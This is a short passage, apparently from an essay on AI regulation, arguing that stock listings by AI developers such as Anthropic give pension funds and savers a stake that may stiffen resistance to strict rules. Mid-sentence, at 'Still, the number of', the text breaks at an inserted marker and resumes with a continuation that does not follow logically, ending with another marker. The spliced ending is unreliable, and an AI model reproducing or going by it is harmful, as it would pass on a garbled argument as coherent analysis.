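Share listings may strengthen the industry by giving voters across the country a financial stake in it. Cavers attributed the power of food and drug makers partly to their presence in almost every House member's district. AI developers employ relatively few people in a few cities. But when a company lists its shares, as Anthropic has, pension funds and savers across the country begin to own it, and they lose money if a rule lowers its value. Listing also helps regulators, because listed companies must disclose more about their risks. Still, the number of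 voters with something to lose will probably grow each year, so a strict law may meet less resistance in 2027 than in 2030.
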